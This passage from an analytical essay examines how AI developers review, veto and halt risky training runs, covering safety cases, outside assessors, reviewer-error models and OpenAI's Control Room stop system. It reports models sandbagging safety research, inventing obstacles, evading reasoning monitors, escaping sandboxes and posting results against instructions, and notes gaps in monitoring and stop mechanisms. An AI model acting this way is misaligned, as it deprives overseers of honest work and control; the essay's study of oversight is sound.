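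Astra also has more control over the wording of its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve a problem while following instructions about how to word their reasoning. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (fragments of text) long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This ability is harmless in itself, but the more easily a model can shape its reasoning, the less a reviewer can treat that text as a record of how the model reached a decision.

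OpenAI's most worrying results come mainly from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and on its tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol. In one sabotage test, a highly sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly everything. The system OpenAI uses in practice did less well because it sometimes didn't give the sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team. A reviewer should ask what the monitors recorded at every priority, not just how many urgent alerts there were.

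Weaker monitoring makes the absence of alerts less reassuring. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a run contains serious misbehaviour. If the monitor would catch it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, seeing no alerts lowers that chance to about 1%. If the monitor would catch it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. The safety case could include the same sentence, "monitoring found no serious incidents", in both situations.

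OpenAI wrote that if later models declined in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to show that models were aligned. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings and predicts that this kind of monitoring will soon be of little use where it matters most. That may be too pessimistic, since monitors that could see both reasoning and actions still caught some sabotage and escape attempts. But reviewers can apply a limit to a run only if they know what the limit is and have a recent measurement to compare with it.

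Models can also weaken the evidence by doing safety work badly. OpenAI researchers noticed that on safety tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then tested it on matched tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when they presented a task as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where researchers first saw the problem, the monitors had not flagged it as misalignment, according to the OpenAI post quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It took people who knew what good work looked like to spot it. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically, and suggested that it might find the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. Whatever the cause, a team that uses such a model to build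 its safety tests may end up with poor tests and not know it.

### What a safety case can leave out

By the time these results reach a veto holder, the training team has turned them into an argument. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, who study safety assurance at the University of York, criticise how AI researchers have adopted such arguments, known as safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision.

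They mainly object that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because test planes haven't crashed. A safety case should likewise begin before development and continue until the system goes out of use. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

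OpenAI's guidelines answer part of this criticism, since the case comes before the run and covers more than test results. But they do not cover pretraining. If the pretraining data gave the model a dangerous ability, the RL team would start with that problem and might treat it as something they could not change.

A training team that needs approval also has a reason to look harder for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence, and it can do so without stating anything false. In one version of the AISI test, Astra went outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. A safety case could truthfully cite the second figure as evidence that the model respects clear limits, but the reviewer would need the first to judge how the model behaves when instructions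 are written carelessly. A test that the team decided not to run is even harder for the reviewer to notice than an omitted result.

Lack of time can have the same effect. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson was writing about launches, but a team with a training deadline could also favour quick tests over revealing ones.

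Some critics would abandon safety cases. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that they have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and his co-authors reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about whether companies under commercial pressure will write proper safety cases. Frontier AI does not yet have established standards for what a safety case must cover, as aviation and nuclear power do.

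A hazard log, one of the tools they recommend, might help a veto holder more than a better argument would. It is a running list of the dangers an organisation has identified and must deal with. If the two employees' emails about monitoring had gone into one, a reviewer could have compared the log with the safety case and asked why nobody had acted on the emails.

### How far a dissent report helps

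The dissent report is the guidelines' main defence against a one-sided case. It resembles what safety engineers call a risk case, an argument that a system is dangerous. Feakins and his co-authors note that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, considered risk cases and rejected them. Their rejection is only weak evidence against OpenAI's idea, because the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, while OpenAI wants both documents.

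A dissenter can point out a weak inference or an unlikely assumption, and a separate risk estimate makes disagreement hard to hide. If the training team puts the chance of a serious escape at 0.1% and the dissenter puts it at 5%, the reviewer knows what to ask about. Missing evidence is a harder problem, because a dissenter who works only from the finished case sees the same selection of results as the reviewer. To find what the team omitted, the dissenter would need the raw transcripts, a list of the tests the team ran or dropped, and enough computing time to run new ones. A dissent report written over a weekend from the team's own document would formally satisfy the rule but add little to what the reviewer already had.

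### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving outsiders longer and deeper access than a three-day test allows. At Anthropic, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest.

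OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe the work of the other three assessors.

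| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
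| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
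| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of these projects address the weaknesses described above. METR can look for incidents that never triggered an alert, and Transluce can look for gaps in the tests and will have access to safety case documents. thezvi objects that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. An assessor might find a flaw in a test without learning that an executive had turned down a request for more monitoring.

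Both companies had sought considerable control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported. After an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of METR's findings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the new terms still make it easy to hide things. A redaction keeps outsiders from learning that the veto holder had a warning, though the veto holder works for the company and may be free to read the full version.

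In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He pointed out that employees can read so much material that a small team with the same access will leave some of it unexamined. Krell sells security services, but his point is sound. Six people can investigate a few questions well, so it matters a great deal who chooses those questions.

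The terms that Reuters and thezvi describe cover access and publication but do not let any assessor stop a run. A finding is therefore most useful if it reaches a veto holder before the next checkpoint decision, and Apollo's published reports may come too late. A private warning would be quicker, but OpenAI limits which employees the assessors can talk to. If they cannot speak directly to any of the three reviewers, they may have to rely on the training team to pass the warning on.

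## How many dangerous runs several vetoes would catch

Reviewers can misjudge a run even when they have good evidence about it. Having several vetoes can stop more dangerous runs, but it can also stop more safe ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often reviewers are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The error rates of real reviewers are unknown, so this example uses invented numbers. Three reviewers judge each run separately, and each objects to a dangerous run with probability 0.6 and to a safe run with probability 0.1.

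### One reviewer, a majority, or a veto for each

If all three reviewers have a veto, a dangerous run goes ahead only when none of them objects. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so they stop 93.6% of dangerous runs. A safe run also needs all three approvals, which it gets with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so they mistakenly stop 27.1% of safe runs.

Under majority rule, a run stops when at least two of the three reviewers object. The probability of a stop is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648 for a dangerous run and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 for a safe run.

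| Rule | Share of dangerous runs stopped | Share of safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| Three reviewers, any one approval is enough | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 0.648 | 0.028 |
| Three reviewers, a veto for each | 0.936 | 0.271 |

A majority of three reviewers lets through fewer dangerous runs than a single reviewer and stops fewer safe ones. Individual vetoes let through far fewer dangerous runs than a majority does, but they stop nearly ten times as many safe runs.

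To compare the two rules, let *d* be the share of runs that are dangerous, *L* the loss when a dangerous run goes ahead, and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. Switching from majority rule to vetoes catches another 0.288 of dangerous runs, which saves 0.288 × *dL* per run on average. It also stops another 0.243 of safe runs, which costs 0.243 × (1 − *d*)*C*. Dividing 0.243 by 0.288 gives 0.84, so vetoes are better when

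*dL* > 0.84 × (1 − *d*)*C*.

The left side is the expected loss from dangerous runs if nobody stopped any of them. The right side is 0.84 times the expected loss from stopping every safe run. How hard this test is to pass depends heavily on how rare dangerous runs are. A missed stop has to cause about 3.4 times as much loss as a false stop if one run in five is dangerous, and about 84 times as much if one in a hundred is.

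There is also an upper limit. Once *dL* is more than about 11.4 times (1 − *d*)*C*, even a run that all three reviewers have approved is too risky, and the best rule is to stop every run. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, this happens when a missed stop is about 1,100 times as bad as a false one. Someone who expects a missed stop to cause a global catastrophe could easily accept that ratio, and for them three vetoes held by reviewers this fallible would not be enough.

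### Organisations that need one approval or all of them

The economics paper *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) studies the same choice in organisations that accept or reject projects. It compares two ways of arranging two reviewers. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, so one approval is enough. In a hierarchy, both must approve. If each reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the hierarchy with probability *p*². With the error rates in the example, a polyarchy would let through 64% of dangerous runs and 99% of safe ones, while a hierarchy would let through 16% of dangerous runs and 81% of safe ones.

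Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend this to committees of any size that require a fixed number of approvals. They prove that majority rule is best when the two kinds of mistake matter equally overall and each member is equally prone to both. Requiring more approvals than a majority is better when bad projects weigh more heavily and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. Their condition for requiring unanimity gives the 0.84 in the example.

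That threshold is below 1 because the hypothetical reviewers miss 40% of dangers but raise false alarms about only 10% of safe runs. If both error rates were 25%, the threshold would be 3. A company therefore has less reason to give each reviewer a veto if its reviewers tend to raise false alarms than if they tend to miss dangers.

Sah and Stiglitz also find that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee, so giving every new member a veto eventually makes the rule too strict. Ten reviewers with vetoes would catch almost every dangerous run in the example, but they would also stop 65% of safe ones. Requiring all ten approvals would beat requiring nine only if *dL* were more than about 246 times (1 − *d*)*C*. This counts against the widest version of Mowshowitz's proposal, in which board members and technical staff would hold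 vetoes alongside the executives.

Improving reviewers often helps more than adding them. A fourth veto holder would raise the catch rate from 0.936 to 0.974, and the share of safe runs stopped from 0.271 to 0.344. Raising each original reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous run from 0.6 to 0.7 would achieve almost the same catch rate, 0.973. If the three did this without vetoing more safe runs, the share of safe runs stopped would stay at 0.271. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) emphasises the time and effort that people spend on a decision, because they can usually extract only part of what they need from the data. Giving reviewers an extra day with the transcripts might improve safety more than adding another veto holder.

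Review takes work, and the amount depends on how the reviews are arranged. Everyone in a committee studies every project, whereas a project that fails at the first level of a hierarchy never reaches the second. If OpenAI's three reviewers read safety cases one after another and stopped at the first veto, a dangerous run would take 1.56 readings on average instead of three. The drawback is that the second and third reviewers would know that a colleague had already approved the run.

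### Shared blind spots and shared responsibility

So far we have assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently, which means that if one misses a danger, the others are still just as likely to notice it. Real reviewers read the same safety case and rely on the same tests and monitors, so they will often miss the same things.

Suppose 30% of dangerous runs look clean to everyone, so nobody objects to them. The three vetoes work as before on the other 70%, so the catch rate falls to 0.7 × 0.936 = 0.655. Adding reviewers can't raise it above 0.7. (The false alarms that halt safe runs might also stop some clean-looking dangerous runs, but only by luck.) Failures like those that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured in its long-running model could look clean to all three reviewers.

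Good individual records would not reveal the problem. If each reviewer still caught 60% of all dangerous runs, but only from the visible 70%, each would catch about 86% of the visible ones, and the three together would catch nearly all of those. Together they would catch 69.8% of all dangerous runs, compared with 93.6% for independent reviewers with identical records. The second and third vetoes would add less than 10 percentage points to what the first reviewer catches alone.

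Reviewers can also become less careful because they know others are checking. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) note in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's structure affects the errors its members make, as well as how those errors combine. If each of three reviewers relies on the other two and catches only 40% of dangerous runs, together they catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, which is still more than the 60% one careful reviewer catches. Each reviewer's rate would have to fall to about 26% before the three caught no more than that one reviewer.

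Reviewers' reliance on each other is therefore less damaging than a large shared blind spot in this example, and it is probably easier to fix. A company could ask each reviewer to investigate a different part of the safety case in depth, or to record a verdict before seeing the others'. Neither measure helps if the evidence is missing from everything the reviewers read.

### Asking again after a refusal

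A team whose run has been vetoed could submit it again. If a dangerous run has a 6.4% chance of passing all three independent reviewers, and each new review is independent of the last, the chance that it passes at least once in five submissions is 1 − 0.936⁵, or about 28%. Resubmission would in effect put a polyarchy on top of the company's hierarchy, since the run would need to pass only one review.

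Resubmission also allows safe runs that were wrongly blocked to go ahead. After one independent second attempt, the reviewers would still block 88% of dangerous runs, but only 7% of safe ones. Allowing one resubmission is therefore a sensible way to correct wrongful blocks, and the danger comes from allowing an unlimited number.

The assumption of independence is doubtful here too. Reviewers who remember their earlier objection may repeat it, which would make 0.28 too high. The figure would be too low if the team learned which paragraphs had worried the reviewers and rewrote those without changing the run. Reviewers would therefore need to see a list of changes to the training environment, the safeguards or the model, not just a revised safety case.

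Checkpoint reviews have the opposite effect, because a run must pass every one of them to finish. Five independent reviews would wrongly stop a safe run at least once with probability 1 − 0.729⁵ = 0.79. The number of required reviews therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers.

### Whether reviewers would act on their own warnings

All these figures assume that a reviewer who sees a warning will object. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, challenge the same assumption about juries. When a conviction requires unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror with private doubts may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, and vote to convict anyway.

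In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, this reasoning can make unanimity worse at preventing both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise as the jury grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term Jury Paradox for the further result that, under unanimity, this probability does not approach zero as the jury grows.

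Letting a dangerous run proceed corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant, since both require everyone to agree. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs, or 20%, are dangerous, and one reviewer sees a warning in 120 of the dangerous runs and 80 of the safe ones. A run with a warning then has a 60% chance of being dangerous. But the reviewer assumes that neither colleague saw a warning, because otherwise one of them would stop the run anyway. Both colleagues would see nothing in about 19 of the 120 dangerous runs and 65 of the 80 safe ones, so the chance of danger falls to 19 in 84, or 23%.

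A reviewer who wants to stop only runs that are more likely dangerous than safe would object at 60% but not at 23%. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would object to anything, and a colleague's approval would no longer be evidence of safety. The model's equilibrium lies between these extremes, with each reviewer objecting to about 35% of the warnings they see. Three vetoes would then stop only 51% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones. Majority rule would still stop 65% of dangerous runs and 3% of safe ones, because a reviewer's vote matters only when exactly one colleague objects, and a second warning then puts the chance of danger at 80%. On these assumptions, vetoes stop fewer dangerous runs and more safe ones than majority rule does, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue.

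One reply is that a 23% chance of danger may be reason enough to stop a run. At that probability, stopping is worthwhile if allowing a dangerous run is more than about 3.4 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Vetoes beat majority rule at the same threshold when one run in five is dangerous, because the two rules give different results only when exactly one of the three reviewers objects. So if the harm from dangerous runs is great enough to justify having vetoes, it also justifies stopping a run when only one reviewer objects.

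That solves the problem only if the reviewer weighs delay against danger in the same way as whoever designed the rule. A research leader who cares more about delay could honestly conclude that 23% is too low to justify a veto. Adding reviewers also weakens the case for a veto, because the chance of danger after a lone warning falls to 5.5% with five reviewers and 0.1% with ten.

Another reply is that people talk before they vote. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror has to guess what the others saw, whereas OpenAI's three reviewers could ask each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the jury models to include communication and mistrials. A training veto is probably closer to a mistrial than to an acquittal, because the run can be reviewed again. If the reviewers share everything they know and agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be, they should all put the probability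 of danger at 23% after one warning, or 80% after two, and the choice of voting rule hardly matters. A veto matters when a reviewer remains unconvinced after the discussion, or when a colleague has withheld information.

Experimental evidence partly supports each side. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people into groups of three or six, required either a majority or a unanimous vote, and let some groups deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But individual votes matched the theory better than group decisions did. This supports the claim that people are tempted to discount their own warnings more than the claim that unanimity must produce worse verdicts. The size of the effect may not carry over to executives with years of experience and a schedule to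 keep.

Feddersen doubts that discussion solves the problem. He told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. With vetoes, a research leader who thinks a minor anomaly is harmless might not mention it to a nervous colleague who could stop the run alone. Mentioning it would be less risky under majority rule. If the reviewers wrote down their verdicts and reasons separately before meeting, they would keep some independence and could still correct each other.

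### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone is honest and acts on their own judgement, vetoes give the most influence to whoever is most worried. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with the reverse situation, in which any member of a group can take an action alone. For instance, one of several scientists might publish a dangerous discovery that the others want to keep secret. Each person estimates the value of the action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The more people there are, the more likely someone is to overestimate the value badly enough to act when they shouldn't.

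The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). The unilateralist's curse arises because the group's most extreme estimate decides the outcome, so it can occur even when nobody is selfish or biased towards action.

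Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Their example is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many of those vetoes serve national interests, but some may reflect honest differences about what would be good for everyone.

In their model, a single reviewer wrongly judges a run harmful 16% of the time when the run's true value is positive and equal to one standard deviation of the reviewer's error. The probability that at least one reviewer makes this mistake is 40% with three veto holders and 58% with five. The rates for one and three reviewers are higher than the 10% and 27.1% in the earlier example because this run is closer to the borderline, where vetoes are most likely to block worthwhile runs.

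As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act or block alone. A veto holder could assume that they are the most pessimistic of the group and ask whether they would still object. The same reasoning reduced 60% to 23%. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the value of an action is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the spread of true values. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. To justify blocking, the estimate would have to be below −0.54 with two people and below −1 with four.

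They also suggest a majority vote, which would remove the curse but abolish the veto. The earlier comparison of missed and false stops shows why a company might not want that. When missed stops are much worse, a rule that leans towards stopping can be right, and a veto holder who defers too readily to colleagues defeats its purpose. A reviewer correcting for their own pessimism should recheck a weak objection, but shouldn't drop a strong one because two people disagree.

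*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticises the principle, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly show that conformity is beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They answer that the curse may sometimes have helped by offsetting a separate tendency to defer too much.

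If schedule pressure, like that in the OpenAI executives' reply to the two worried employees, makes reviewers approve training runs too readily, the extra caution from several vetoes may bring the company closer to stopping the right number. The model can't be used to estimate how much closer, because it treats everyone's estimates as unbiased.

The curse also applies in its original form to the whole industry. If three developers are each considering the same dangerous kind of run, and each has three veto holders who together would stop it with probability 0.936, the probability that at least one developer goes ahead is 0.18. The industry can therefore miss too many dangerous runs even if one company stops too many safe ones. Adding vetoes at a careful company would do little to stop a rival that has none. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about national laws, which can let the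 most enthusiastic country decide for everybody.

### Whether a company can undo a false stop

The usual case for vetoes is that a company can restart a run it stopped by mistake but cannot undo a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can reverse a decision, but add that reversing it wastes resources and that some harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake.

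A stopped run keeps its saved parameters, and the company may learn more about its models during the pause, even if the stop later looks mistaken. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company used the August hold on its largest RL run to test its safeguards on smaller runs.

However, the lost time can't be recovered. Help Net Security reported in August that many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in this migration, which suggests that the stop had delayed research that could make later runs safer. Expanded monitoring also continued after the restart, and OpenAI estimated that it used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitored. These measures followed a real breach, but a mistaken veto could delay the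 same kinds of work.

Competition can make a short delay harder to recover from. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear lead among the most capable models. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. If a competitor doesn't hold back, a company that stops by mistake can resume training but may not regain its position. That loss matters less to society than to shareholders, unless the competitor that moves ahead is less careful.

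The case for vetoes depends heavily on how rare dangerous runs are. Suppose that each false stop in the example causes two weeks of delay. If one run in five is dangerous, vetoes beat majority rule when a missed stop is at least as bad as about seven weeks of delay. An incident like the Hugging Face breach in July, which led to a two-week pause and a longer hold on the largest run, could plausibly be that bad for OpenAI alone, without counting the harm to others. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, a missed stop has to be as bad as more than three years of delay, so the argument for vetoes depends on preventing something much worse than that breach.

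A company would also have trouble learning its own false-stop rate, because nobody sees what a vetoed run would have done, whereas a missed stop may show up as an incident. One way to measure both false stops and missed stops is to give reviewers old safety cases whose outcomes they don't know, mixed with others in which testers have planted a serious flaw. The company could then check whether the reviewers miss the same flaws, which matters more for the value of a third veto than how often any one reviewer is right.

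## How a run is stopped, kept stopped and restarted

A veto has no effect until something cuts off the model. Stopping an RL run is harder than switching off one computer, because the run uses many machines at once, follows code that its own researchers wrote and may call several models. On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system for stopping such work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that generates output from a model and can halt any of them.

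### From a decision to a halt

Control Room gives jobs permission to run and can withdraw it. When a researcher starts a job, such as an RL experiment or an evaluation, the job's code requests a unique identifier. Each time the job needs output from the model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the company's chips. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

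A researcher or a monitoring system stops a job by telling Control Room to terminate it. The engine then refuses the job's requests, so the model produces no more output for it. This halts an RL run because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and without output there are no new attempts to score. In pretraining the model learns from existing text, so refusing requests would presumably not stop the run, and OpenAI would need another way to do so.

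OpenAI put the check in the engine because research code changes often and is written by many teams, while all research jobs use a small number of engine designs. A stop therefore works even if the experiment's code is broken, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. It also applies to every model and engine the job uses. OpenAI continuously searches for engines started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

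The halt takes up to 35 seconds. To cope with the volume of requests, the system briefly stores recent permissions, so an engine may keep working for a short time on a permission that Control Room has withdrawn. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it returns, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker who brought down the service would stop OpenAI's research but not free a model from control. The drawback is that one fault can halt every project at once, and researchers with a deadline may then look for a way around the check.

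The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Diario TI also notes that the figure comes from OpenAI and that nobody outside the company has validated it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model. For example, a program the model had already launched might go on copying files or sending requests. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

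A team could relaunch the work from a terminated run by requesting a new identifier, because termination applies only to the old one. The safeguard against this is OpenAI's rule that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If a veto cancelled that approval and Control Room then refused an identifier to any job relying on it, the veto would also block later attempts. Neither Raj nor Diario TI describes such an automatic check, and without one, keeping the run stopped would depend on the team's willingness to respect the veto.

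### Thirty minutes to rule out an alert

Most halts will probably begin with an alert, long before a senior reviewer hears of the problem. Under its August 2026 rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

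The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If it had applied to the June 27 alert before the Hugging Face breach, doubt alone would have been enough to justify pausing the evaluation. But the rule covers only highest-priority alerts, so the 30 minutes could never start if an automated system ranked an alert too low.

If each step took as long as the targets allow, a model could keep acting for about an hour after its behaviour first surfaced, which is long enough to do damage. OpenAI reported that in one internal evaluation, a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods took an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox and upload its work to a public website. A 30-minute limit is much better than no limit, but it works better against slow intrusions than quick ones.

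The rule also leaves the final step to people. If a tired engineer acknowledges the alert and then can't decide what to do, the automatic pause in the September guidelines would not start, and the engineer would have to stop the run without being sure that anything was wrong.

### When the automatic stop failed

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and used it to query an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the August rule applied to this alert, the run ended roughly two hours after the deadline for a pause.

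NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run's failure to stop had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The wording suggests that staff took the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that the case did not call for one. A broken automatic stop can therefore be worse than none, because people who would otherwise have acted assume that the run doesn't need to be stopped. One remedy is to tell whoever is on duty to end the run if the alert is still unresolved after 30 minutes, whatever the automatic system has done.

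Control Room deals with the mechanical part of this failure, because the engine enforces the stop without the research job's cooperation. It does less about the confusion, since a person or a monitor still has to send the order. Diario TI notes that OpenAI cites the September incident as an example of successful detection but does not explicitly present Control Room as a response to it.

David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge, and cited the failed "kill switch" as evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the failure, which supports his claim. But the system does more than fix that failure, because its fail-closed design protects against a problem that OpenAI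 has not reported having.

### What remains after a halt

A halt leaves saved copies of the model untouched. Anyone with access could load one into a new job, and Control Room would treat that job as separate from the terminated one. To stop a model completely, OpenAI therefore has to find every job that uses it, which its staff at first failed to do in July.

Halting a run also doesn't retrieve what the model has already produced. During the internal evaluation mentioned above, OpenAI's long-horizon model found a better way to train a small language model in a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which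 the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The method was useful and harmless, but an exploit could have spread the same way.

Other runs inside the company may have used data or grades from the stopped model. Those runs have their own identifiers, and their teams may believe the veto doesn't concern them. Even with the tracing that the September guidelines call for, a reviewer would have to decide whether to stop those runs too, replace the data or accept the risk.

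What the model itself has learned is harder to undo. After the September incident, OpenAI ended the affected run instead of continuing it from the same point, according to the Israeli news site Srugim. This was the more cautious choice because a model rewarded for an unauthorised shortcut may be more likely to take it again. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes that tendency only if engineers know when the model began to learn it.

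### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August measures began immediately after the Hugging Face breach, when the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. OpenAI reported in September that it had started that run on August 28.

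OpenAI said in its post that this work had become more urgent because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Yet Forlini reported that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The two statements are compatible, but together they leave it unclear what would oblige OpenAI to pause next time. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said that OpenAI had acted on its commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace safety. He described this as a step by the company and credited no individual.

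After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company gave its account of the restart three weeks later, on October 23.

OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Altman called the decision to cancel the model's release part of the normal course of business, according to thezvi.

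Less is public about Anthropic's pauses. In an August 31 post, the company said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the tasks and sandboxes in which a model trains) for several weeks. InfoCom gives no reason for the company's six-week pretraining delay.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming | Who decided, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
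| OpenAI, long-horizon model | The model got around its sandbox and other controls | Employees' access | Not published; access was back several weeks before July 20 | New safeguards, tested by replaying earlier failures | The company |
| OpenAI, August RL pause | Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | No pass mark published; OpenAI hardened its environments and extended monitoring | The company, with Altman explaining |
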